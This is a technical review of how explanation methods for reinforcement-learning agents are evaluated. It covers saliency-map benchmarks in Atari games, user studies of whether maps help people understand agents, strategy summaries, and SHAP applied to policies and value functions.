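SARFA had the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout, where LIME did best. For Q-values, either Occlusion Sensitivity or LIME came first. The maps show the same split between advantage and value. In Ms. Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted the points total, which is relevant to the state's value but not to where to turn, while the other methods often highlighted it.

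The scores behind these averages vary a lot from frame to frame. Occlusion Sensitivity's average of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2, and LIME's average of 7.48 in Breakout has a standard deviation of 9.6. Tuning also helped the methods, because Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen ones that did well on this same kind of test. They tuned on only ten frames, all from Ms. Pac-Man, so the settings may suit that game best.

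The ranking depended heavily on what Huber and colleagues used to hide the pixels. When they repeated the test with random noise instead of black, most of the leads disappeared, and random maps beat every method on advantage scores in Frostbite and Space Invaders. They suspected a mismatch between how the methods and the test hid pixels, so they switched Occlusion Sensitivity from black patches to grey ones. Its Q-value score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 under noise, but fell to roughly the level of a random map under black. Blurring, which its designers had chosen partly to avoid adding new information, suited the noise test but did badly on the black one.

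A high score partly reflects that the saliency method and the test hid pixels in similar ways. Huber and colleagues conclude that no method shows in general which region mattered most for a decision. Each method shows only how a particular kind of change affects a particular output. For instance, SARFA with black circles can indicate which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man.

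### VisionMask's scores

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask, their trained mask generator, in six environments. They compared it with LIME, RISE, blurring, SARFA and Explainer, another trained generator that its designers had made for image classifiers. Besides insertion and deletion, they measured accuracy, the percentage of test frames in which the agent chose the same action after seeing only the frame overlaid with the mask. All figures are percentages, and a lower deletion score is better:

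| Environment | Accuracy: VisionMask | Accuracy: best other | Insertion: VisionMask | Insertion: best other | Deletion: VisionMask | Deletion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 92.2 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.3 | 41.2 | 39.1 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
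| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 97.6 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

VisionMask leads on every measure except deletion in Super Mario Bros., but its insertion and deletion leads in VizDoom and the driving simulator are half a point or less, and the table gives no margin of error. It was also trained to do almost exactly what accuracy measures, which is to get the agent to choose the same action from the masked frame. That is a legitimate goal for a mask, but it favors VisionMask in the comparison. The blurring method, whose maps were never meant to serve as masks, scored only 16.9% for accuracy in Super Mario Bros.

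Highlighting more of the frame is an easy way to raise accuracy, and a mask that covered the whole frame would score 100%. RISE reached 92.6% in Ms. Pac-Man with maps that gave nearly every pixel a similar score. Its maps were also the most stable under small changes to the frame, but this would be expected of nearly uniform maps.

The choice of replacement pixels also affected these scores. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 with the game's background as the replacement, 56.9 with a blur and 51.7 with black. The difference of almost 16 points between background and black is far larger than VisionMask's lead in any of the other five environments. But black gave the best deletion score.

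### Frames that the game would never draw

These results depend on the replacement because the tests run the network on images unlike any in its training. A Breakout agent learns from frames with a paddle, a wall and usually a ball. Halfway through a deletion test, it may receive a frame with holes in the wall, half a paddle and no ball. Its training doesn't ensure sensible outputs for such a frame. If the chosen action's probability drops, the deleted pixels may have been important, or the frame may just be too different from the training frames.

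Huber and colleagues' insertion scores suggest that hiding parts of a frame can inflate an agent's Q-values. Each Q-value curve ends at 1 because they divided by the Q-value of the original frame. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the scores suggests, the area under the curve is its average height. Occlusion Sensitivity's score of 5.65 in Frostbite then means that partly hidden frames had Q-values averaging more than five times the original. Dividing by small original values could inflate this figure, but the researchers also report that their agents sometimes valued a completely hidden frame above the real one. Hiding the frame can hardly improve an agent's prospects in the game, yet the inflated Q-values raise the insertion score, which is treated as evidence of a good map.

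Researchers who work on image classifiers have had the same trouble, because removing pixels can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes two responses. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the classifier on the altered images, and found that several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings. Others replace the removed pixels with values that keep the image closer to the training distribution.

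Neither solution is easy to apply to agents. A retrained agent may use different information from the original, as in the robot-sensor experiments, and it also visits different states. Realistic filling requires judging what the game could look like. For example, removing the ball from Pong and repairing the background produces a clean image, but one that may occur only between points.

### What a score for one step leaves out

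An insertion, deletion or accuracy test runs the network on altered versions of one recorded frame and then moves to another. The game never continues from the action the network chose on the altered frame. A map can therefore score high even if it omits features that are vital a few seconds later.

VisionMask's accuracy of 98.7% in Ms. Pac-Man means that about 13 actions in every 1,000 differ. If the differences were independent, the chance of getting through 100 decisions without one would be about 27%. The accuracy figure counts every difference equally, but how much one matters depends on when it happens. A different turn may be harmless in an empty corridor but fatal next to a ghost.

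If masking changed the agent's action, the agent would then reach different states. Zuo and colleagues took their test frames from the original agent's play, so their scores don't cover states that only the masked agent would visit. One could include those states by letting the agent play whole games while seeing only the highlighted pixels, then comparing its return with the original agent's. That would test whether the masks preserve good play, but not why the agent chose a particular action.

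### A machine whose workings are known

All these tests lack an independent account of how the network reaches its output. Maier and colleagues built their differentiable Atari console to provide such an account, though for the console rather than the network. They took the idea from Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor closely related to the one in the Atari 2600. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised, even with perfect data.

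Researchers can inspect every instruction, memory byte and pixel of the emulated console, but a computer works in discrete steps, for which gradients are usually zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues therefore run the exact machine forwards and use a smooth approximation of it to pass gradients backwards. The resulting gradients follow the real sequence of events, but they are substitutes for derivatives that the real machine doesn't have.

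They tried this on one scene from Space Invaders, asking how pushing the joystick right affects the screen. It moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of the screen. Used as a saliency map, that gradient would imply that the joystick has no effect. When the researchers added a smooth approximation of the position, 100% of the gradient fell on the cannon. Working in the opposite direction, from cannon movement to joystick, they got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

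These are the study's only attribution scores, and they compare two ways of computing a gradient. Maier and colleagues did not test blurring, SARFA, LIME, SHAP or any other standard explainer, and they describe the system as "not yet an XAI [explainable AI] benchmark". The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because they knew where the ordinary gradient failed and put the approximation there. The ordinary gradient's failure is more informative, because it is a confirmed case of a gradient missing a real cause.

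The study includes no policy network, so its result doesn't extend to trained agents. A possible next step is to write a simple policy by hand, such as moving the paddle towards the ball, and run the usual explainers on it. The correct map would be known in advance, but researchers would still have to show that a method that works on a hand-written policy also works on a network that learned its policy.

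## Whether the maps help people understand agents

People can be misled by an accurate saliency map or feel well informed by an inaccurate one. Only experiments with people can show whether this happens, and such experiments are uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers it covered.

The experiments also differ in whether they measure understanding, trust or satisfaction. Understanding means giving correct answers about the agent, such as what it will do next. Trust is willingness to rely on the agent, which is desirable only if the agent is reliable. Satisfaction is how highly people rate the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often collect only ratings of confidence or understanding. These ratings measure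 people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it helped them do anything.

### Spotting the agent that used the hints

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 university students videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. Both came from the hint-pixel experiment. One was overfit and relied on the hints, and the other was a control whose hints were random. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

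The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). The number who chose the overfit agent fell from 15 to 8, and five students couldn't tell either time. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% named the hint pixels. Many of the students therefore learned from the maps what the overfit agent relied on, which they couldn't have learned from watching the agents play.

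It is harder to know how much of the change in the robustness answers came from the maps, because every student saw the plain videos first. Students who are asked the same question after seeing the same clips with coloured patches added may guess that the patches should change their answer. A second group could have watched the plain videos twice to check for this. Greydanus and colleagues also report no significance test, and readers can't run one from the percentages alone, because they don't show how many students switched in each direction. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.016 if seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, but 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away.

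The students also saw only one pair of agents, and the overfit agent's fault was unusually easy to see because its maps highlighted dots that play no part in Breakout. The Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle would be a harder test, since their maps look like those of a good player.

### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues gave 40 participants two tasks using their object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man. In the first, participants watched a five-second clip twice and judged whether three frames of saliency maps came from it. Maps that didn't come from the clip showed Pac-Man in the same part of the maze but making different movements. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The maps therefore contain some information that people can recognise, but people can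 match a map to a clip without knowing why the agent moved.

The second task came closer to that. Participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move, then saw either three ordinary screenshots or the three corresponding maps, and predicted where Pac-Man would go. The maps affected what people expected. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group predicted a left turn to eat a cherry, while 60% of the map group predicted that Pac-Man would continue down towards some pellets. But Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) report in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that the maps didn't clearly make the predictions more accurate. In the studies of image classifiers that they cite, saliency maps did help people predict a network's output, but participants were still right only about 60% of the time.

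*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with 124 students who had no background in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each decision. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's actions and their results.

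Reward bars split a Q-value into the kinds of reward the agent expects:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each c is a type of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. Suppose attacking a fort has a Q-value of 90, made up of +120 for enemy damage and −30 for friendly damage, and attacking a tank has a Q-value of 55, made up of +60 and −5. The bars show that the agent prefers the fort despite expecting more damage to its own side. A saliency map of the total Q-value wouldn't show this trade-off.

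After 14 decisions, the participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Those who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but those who had seen only one of the two did not. Comparing everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't gave a p-value of 0.012, and the same comparison for saliency maps gave 0.086. The reported F statistics imply that the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores and the maps for about 2.4%.

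The descriptions also differed in content. The agent's Q-values included large penalties for harming friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. It had learned these values while taking occasional random actions, some of which hit its own side. Eight participants noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. The maps may have helped them notice this, but about half of all participants had seen maps, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

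Before each decision, the participants also predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw the explanation only afterwards, so it could help only with later predictions. No group became more accurate over the session. Results depended heavily on the situation. At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best.

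Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. With four targets, six types of reward and five saliency maps for each bar, a single decision could involve as many as 120 maps. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Yet they also wrote the best descriptions of the agent at the end, so measuring only descriptions or only predictions would have been misleading.

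### Solving chess puzzles with a map

The most favourable result for saliency maps comes from chess. Puri and colleagues recruited 40 players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of strong club players, and gave them 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map of the chess engine Stockfish made by one of three methods:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
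|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA, which highlights what is specific to the chosen move, helped players solve more puzzles in less time. Puri and colleagues report no significance test. If they divided the puzzles evenly, each condition had about 150 attempts, and the improvement of 16 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. However, attempts by the same player aren't independent.

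The other two methods appear to have hurt players' performance. Puri and colleagues explain that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They describe Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, but their table shows that players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, so either the description or the figure must be wrong.

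The experiment measured whether a map is a good hint. Stockfish had already found a move, so a map of the pieces that mattered to that move reveals part of the solution. A player can use the map without learning anything about how Stockfish evaluates positions or what it would play in a different position.

### Choosing which moments to show

In all these studies, the researchers had to decide which moments of play to show. A game may last thousands of steps, and most reveal little about the agent. A strategy summary is a short collection of clips selected to show how an agent behaves in important situations.

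Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects these situations by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In an empty corridor, Pac-Man's Q-values might range from 19.8 to 20, so the importance is 0.2. Next to a ghost, they might range from 3 to 20, so the importance is 17. The algorithm runs the agent, keeps the moments with the highest importance, and makes a clip from the steps around each one. In the original experiments, each summary had five 40-step clips.

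These five clips could all show very similar escapes from a ghost. To avoid this, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important. In two experiments with 88 participants in total, people were better at picking the stronger of two Ms. Pac-Man agents when they saw either kind of summary than when they saw randomly chosen moments.

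Both versions depend on the agent's own estimates. If an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values next to a ghost may be nearly equal, and the summary will leave out the moments that would expose the problem.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues changed the importance formula for Atari agents, which choose from nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man. Some of these actions are practically interchangeable, and an agent may almost never try some of them, so its lowest Q-value can be meaningless. They therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest, instead of subtracting the lowest. But the new formula gives a low importance when the two best actions are interchangeable, even if most of the others would be disastrous. Suppose "left" and "up-left" both escape a ghost, with Q-values of 20 and 19.9, and every other action has a Q-value of 3. The original formula gives an importance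 of 17, and the new one gives 0.1.

### Summaries with and without maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues then tested summaries and saliency maps together. They recruited 133 people online and assigned each to one of four groups. Two groups saw clips of random moments, and two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. In each pair, one group's clips had saliency maps overlaid in green. The maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Between the network's convolutional layers, this version passes each neuron's relevance only to the input that contributed most.

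The participants watched three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the normal game score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. For each agent, participants described its strategy and selected up to three objects most important to it. They then chose from each pair of agents the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the agent that scored more points. The researchers used this choice to measure appropriate trust.

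| Measure | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for selecting objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the first task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Selecting important moments made more difference than adding maps. The researchers measured effects with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if two groups score equally and 1 if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. In the object task, selecting important moments had an effect of 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them, both significant. In the choice between agents, the effect was 0.30 without maps, which was significant, and 0.13 with them, which was not.

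None of the tests for a benefit from maps reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The closest result came when people chose between agents after seeing random moments with maps (effect 0.21, p = 0.062). People who saw important moments described the agents' strategies somewhat better with maps than without them (effect 0.195, p = 0.088). With maps, they were also more likely to mention that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

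The maps may also have done some harm. Among people who saw random moments, the average object score was 0.73 with maps and 1.50 without. The tests appear to have been one-sided tests for improvement, and the p-value for this comparison was 0.965, so a one-sided test for harm would give about 0.035. The scoring may be one reason. The researchers decided in advance which objects were correct, partly from the rewards each agent had trained on. But an agent that seeks power pills won't necessarily have maps that highlight them, so someone who believed an accurate map could lose points.

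Many participants also made little use of the maps. On average, fewer than a third of their justifications in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread saliency as a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned what mattered. Among the 17 participants with AI training who completed the second task, those with maps did better than those without, but each group had only four or five of these participants, so the result only justifies another study.

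### Identifying the agent's goal

Predicting an agent's next move tests only part of what someone might want to understand. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They used different rewards to train four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

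One hundred people recruited online each answered four questions about each kind of explanation, choosing one of the four goals each time. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
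| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

The results for SARFA are almost exactly what guessing would produce. Of the 100 people, 67 had at least one correct answer and 5 had three or more. If everyone had guessed, those numbers would have been about 68 and 5.

Towers and colleagues suggest that the maps misled people, because the most popular answer for every goal was wrong. This is weak evidence, since guessing would produce the same pattern about a third of the time. The agent that tried to lose a life is a better example. In 37 of 100 answers about it, people said it was trying to eat dots. They may have seen highlighted dots and assumed that the agent wanted them, but a map shows only that the dots affected the agent's output.

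SARFA was the best method in the chess study and came last here, but the tasks were very different. A chess player needed help finding one move, and SARFA explains single moves. A single map is much less useful for identifying an agent's goal, because agents with different goals may respond to the same ghost.

The comparison also favours the videos, which showed people how the agent behaved over time. Towers and colleagues didn't include a group that saw ordinary clips of play, or one that saw clips with SARFA maps added, so their experiment doesn't show whether maps would improve on just watching the agent. The reward forecasts also gave people a shortcut, because only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards. People identified that goal from the forecasts 50.5% of the time, but did little better than chance on the other three.

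Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. More confident answers were more often correct with the videos, but less often correct with the descriptions of the next action. For all four explanations, people's ratings of how well they understood the explanation and how easy it made the task were unrelated to their accuracy, so such ratings can't replace a test of understanding. In Huber, Weitz and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, important moments improved both satisfaction and scores in the object task.

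### Finding faults and looking further ahead

Other studies have set more demanding tests of whether people can find an agent's faults. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants watched a driving agent that behaved normally until a particular event, such as entering a certain lane above another car, made it start trying to hit other vehicles. They had to work out what the event was. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people tried to identify the causes of an agent's failures. The trial measured accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. People could not succeed at either task merely by noticing a suspicious patch of colour, as they could with the hint pixels. A further study could give half the participants saliency maps of the driving agent and test whether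 they find the trigger more often.

None of the saliency experiments asked people to predict a series of the agent's actions. Iyer et al. and Anderson et al. asked for one move at a time. Towers et al. asked about a goal that takes a whole episode to pursue, but not how the agent would pursue it. The chess players may have had to think several moves ahead, but about the position, not about Stockfish's future behaviour.

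The descriptions Anderson and colleagues collected suggest that people don't readily think about an agent's future on their own. Only 13 of the 124 participants mentioned that the agent took later situations into account when choosing an action, and nine of those 13 had seen reward bars. For a direct test, researchers could pause Ms. Pac-Man, show some people a saliency map and others a plain screenshot, and ask both groups to draw Pac-Man's route over the next 20 moves.

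## SHAP applied to policies and value functions

When two objects in a frame carry the same information, saliency methods that hide one part of the frame at a time can miss both. SHAP hides features in many combinations and averages the results, so both objects can get credit. It also works on agents whose input is a short list of measurements, such as a car's speed or the length of a traffic queue, rather than an image.

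### Dividing an output among the features

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. A characteristic function, v, gives the amount that each group of players, or coalition, could win without the others. For an agent, the players are the features of the state, and v(C) is the network's output when only the features in C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

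φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every coalition C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the coalition. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore feature i's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

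In an invented example, a driving agent has two features, its speed and its distance from the car in front. Its probability of braking is 0.3 with no feature known, 0.5 with speed known, 0.6 with distance known and 0.9 with both.

| Order in which the features become known | Contribution of speed | Contribution of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then distance | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
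| Distance, then speed | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. Knowing only speed adds 0.2, and knowing only distance adds 0.3, so the remaining 0.1 arises only when both are known. The Shapley value gives half of that 0.1 to each feature. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell that the features interacted.

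If the two features were copies of the same reading, the probability might be 0.9 whether one or both were known. Hiding one from the full state would then not change the probability, but each would have a Shapley value of 0.3.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
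- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score in it is the sum of its scores in those two.

Additivity is particularly useful for comparing a DQN's actions. If the points display contributes +5 to the Q-values of both moving left and moving right, its contribution to the preference for left over right is the difference between those scores, which is zero.

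### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and three based on Shapley values, all produce the same kind of explanation. It is a simple sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

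Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is missing, φ₀ is the output with no features known, and M is the number of features. For the braking example, the explanation is 0.3 + 0.25 × speed + 0.35 × distance, where speed and distance are each 1 or 0.

Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that such an explanation should have:

- **Local accuracy:** with every feature present, the sum equals the network's actual output.
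- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if a network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall.

For instance, if retraining raised speed's contribution in one order from 0.2 to 0.3 and left it at 0.3 in the other, its average score would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. A method without consistency could give speed a lower score even though the network relied on it more, so comparing an agent's scores before and after training would be risky.

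Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the characteristic function as given. It doesn't determine what the network's output "with only speed known" should mean, so two researchers who define this differently can both compute correct Shapley values for the same decision and get different numbers.

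Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own judgements. In one problem, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned as much money as the highest score, which gives Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. In another, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but 2 with both, so each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 when both are present. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This is evidence that people find SHAP's way of dividing credit reasonable, but they already understood these simple models, so it doesn't show that the scores would help anyone understand an unfamiliar policy.

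### Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features. There are 64 combinations of 6 features, 65,536 of 16, and more than a billion of 30. SHAP therefore usually approximates the scores.

Kernel SHAP works with any model. It hides different combinations of features, records the outputs and fits the additive explanation to them by weighted linear regression. LIME works similarly, but its designers chose the weights by intuition. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression produce Shapley values:

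weight = (M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present. With four features, a combination of one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a combination of two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the explanation to match the output exactly in those two cases.

In the braking example, this fixes φ₀ at 0.3 and the total of the two scores at 0.6. The regression then fits the two remaining outputs, 0.5 with speed alone and 0.6 with distance alone, which have equal weight. Scores of 0.25 for speed and 0.35 for distance predict 0.55 and 0.65. Both predictions are 0.05 too high, and any other division of the 0.6 would give a larger total squared error.

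By default, the current SHAP package tests 2M + 2,048 combinations for an agent with M features, or 2,080 for an agent with 16. It also defaults to keeping only the ten most important features in each explanation, so a zero for any other feature may come from that setting even if the policy uses the feature.

Deep SHAP is faster but works only on neural networks. It compares the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) gives an example where this works better than a gradient. The example function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, even though the output is 1 higher than at a reference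 of 0. Deep SHAP divides the change in output (1) by the change in input (2) to get a multiplier of 1/2, then multiplies this by the change in input to get the correct score of 1.

In a large network, Deep SHAP computes such multipliers for small components and combines them with the chain rule. The scores still add up to the total change in output, but individual scores are only approximate when the features interact nonlinearly, so a correct total doesn't prove that each score is correct.

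### Filling in hidden features

A policy network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to put something in its place. The simplest approach takes values from recorded data without regard to the features that are still known, then averages the outputs:

v(C) = average of f(known features, other features from a random recorded state)

This is off-manifold filling. It treats the features as independent, and when they aren't, it creates states that could never occur. On-manifold filling uses only values that are compatible with the known features:

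v(C) = average of f(s′) over states s′ that match the known features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the on-manifold average. They offered feature independence as an optional assumption to simplify the computation, and Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP usually rely on it. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) warn that when features are correlated, the unrealistic inputs this assumption produces can make Kernel SHAP's explanations very misleading.

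Suppose a lunar lander's policy has two inputs, its height (in the air or on the ground) and whether its legs are touching the ground. In half of the recorded states it is in the air with no contact, and in the other half it is on the ground with contact. It fires its engine with a probability of 0.8 in the air and 0.2 on the ground. To explain a decision in the air, off-manifold filling needs the network's output for a lander that is in the air but touching the ground, and for one that is on the ground but not touching it. The scores depend on those outputs:

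| Network and filling method | Output in the air with contact | Output on the ground without contact | Score for height | Score for contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, off-manifold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Network B, off-manifold | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Network A or B, on-manifold | not used | not used | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Networks A and B behave identically in every state that occurs, but off-manifold filling gives them very different scores. On-manifold filling gives both the same scores. However, because leg contact reveals the height, on-manifold filling gives contact half of the credit even for network A, which ignores contact.

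*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is best in general. Off-manifold scores are true to the model because they credit only features that the network uses, while on-manifold scores are true to the data because they account for how the features vary together. Network B's off-manifold scores would be a useful warning if a leg sensor might break and report contact in mid-air. They are a poor guide to how the agent decides in normal flight, because they depend on the network's output for an impossible state.

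On-manifold filling is more complicated in reinforcement learning because the agent's own behaviour determines which states occur. Beechey and colleagues therefore weight each possible state by how often the agent visits it, given the known features. A short distance to another car usually implies a low speed if the policy always slows down near other cars, but a high speed if it brakes late. Two such policies could get different scores even when they choose the same action in a state for the same reason.

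These frequencies are also hard to estimate. In a small grid world, one can count visits. With continuous measurements, hardly any recorded state will exactly match a known speed of 23.7 metres per second, so one has to build a second model to estimate the missing values, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation.

### What the SHAP package supports

Beechey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the SHAP package implements only off-manifold approximations. That claim is too broad, as the package's current documentation shows, but it still fairly describes what most people get when they use it to explain a policy network.

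Kernel SHAP replaces hidden features with values from a background data set that the user supplies. The SHAP package's standard tool for hiding features in tabular data, the "Independent" masker, does the same and uses at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit. If the background is a single row of zeros, hiding a feature means setting it to zero.

For linear models, SHAP can account for correlations with an "Impute" masker, which estimates hidden values from the known ones. Deep policies aren't linear, so this doesn't solve the problem for most agents. For images, the package can blur or inpaint the hidden regions. Inpainting fills a region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings, but the resulting image may not show a possible game state.

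Users can also write their own masking function, which may return several filled-in versions of a state for the package to average over. Someone with a good model of the states an agent visits could therefore do on-manifold filling within SHAP. Another package, shapiq, includes a tool that estimates the conditional distribution from background data. Users of either package still have to choose suitable data and check that the filled-in states are realistic.

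### Choosing an output

The characteristic functions that Beechey and colleagues give for policies and value functions have the same form:

Policy: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features) × π(a | s′)

State value: v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features) × V(s′)

The sums cover all possible states s′. For Q-values, Q(s′, a) replaces V(s′). The scores are in the units of the chosen output, so policy scores are in probability and value scores are in predicted return.

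Suppose the driving agent's critic predicts a return of 10 when neither feature is known, 8 when only speed is known, 6 when only distance is known, and 2 when both are known. Speed then has a Shapley value of −3 and distance has −5. The high speed and short distance that raise the probability of braking also lower the predicted return. Neither the policy's scores nor the critic's measure a feature's effect on the return the agent actually obtains.

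Averaging also causes problems when an agent chooses from a list of actions. In the game Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If half of the possible states lead to action 1 and half to action 3, the average action number is 2, which would fire the main engine. Beechey and colleagues therefore reject averages of action numbers for discrete actions. Averaging is safe for the probability of each action and for continuous commands such as a steering angle.

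### Traffic lights, power grids and a drone

Beechey and colleagues list six early projects, published between 2019 and 2022, that used SHAP to explain policies, and two that used it to explain a state-value function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) worked with agents that choose the next traffic-light phase. They argued that cities would need explanations before using these agents, especially at complicated junctions such as roundabouts with traffic lights.

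Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, later used SHAP to measure how each feature affected each action of a Q-learning agent. They also reported a 21.49% improvement in travel time, which is evidence for the controller but not for the accuracy of the explanations.

Both value-function projects came from research on power grids. In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied agents that respond to grid emergencies. According to Beechey and colleagues, the SHAP scores in that paper apply to the state-value function. If so, an engineer couldn't conclude from a voltage reading's high score that the reading had triggered a particular emergency action.

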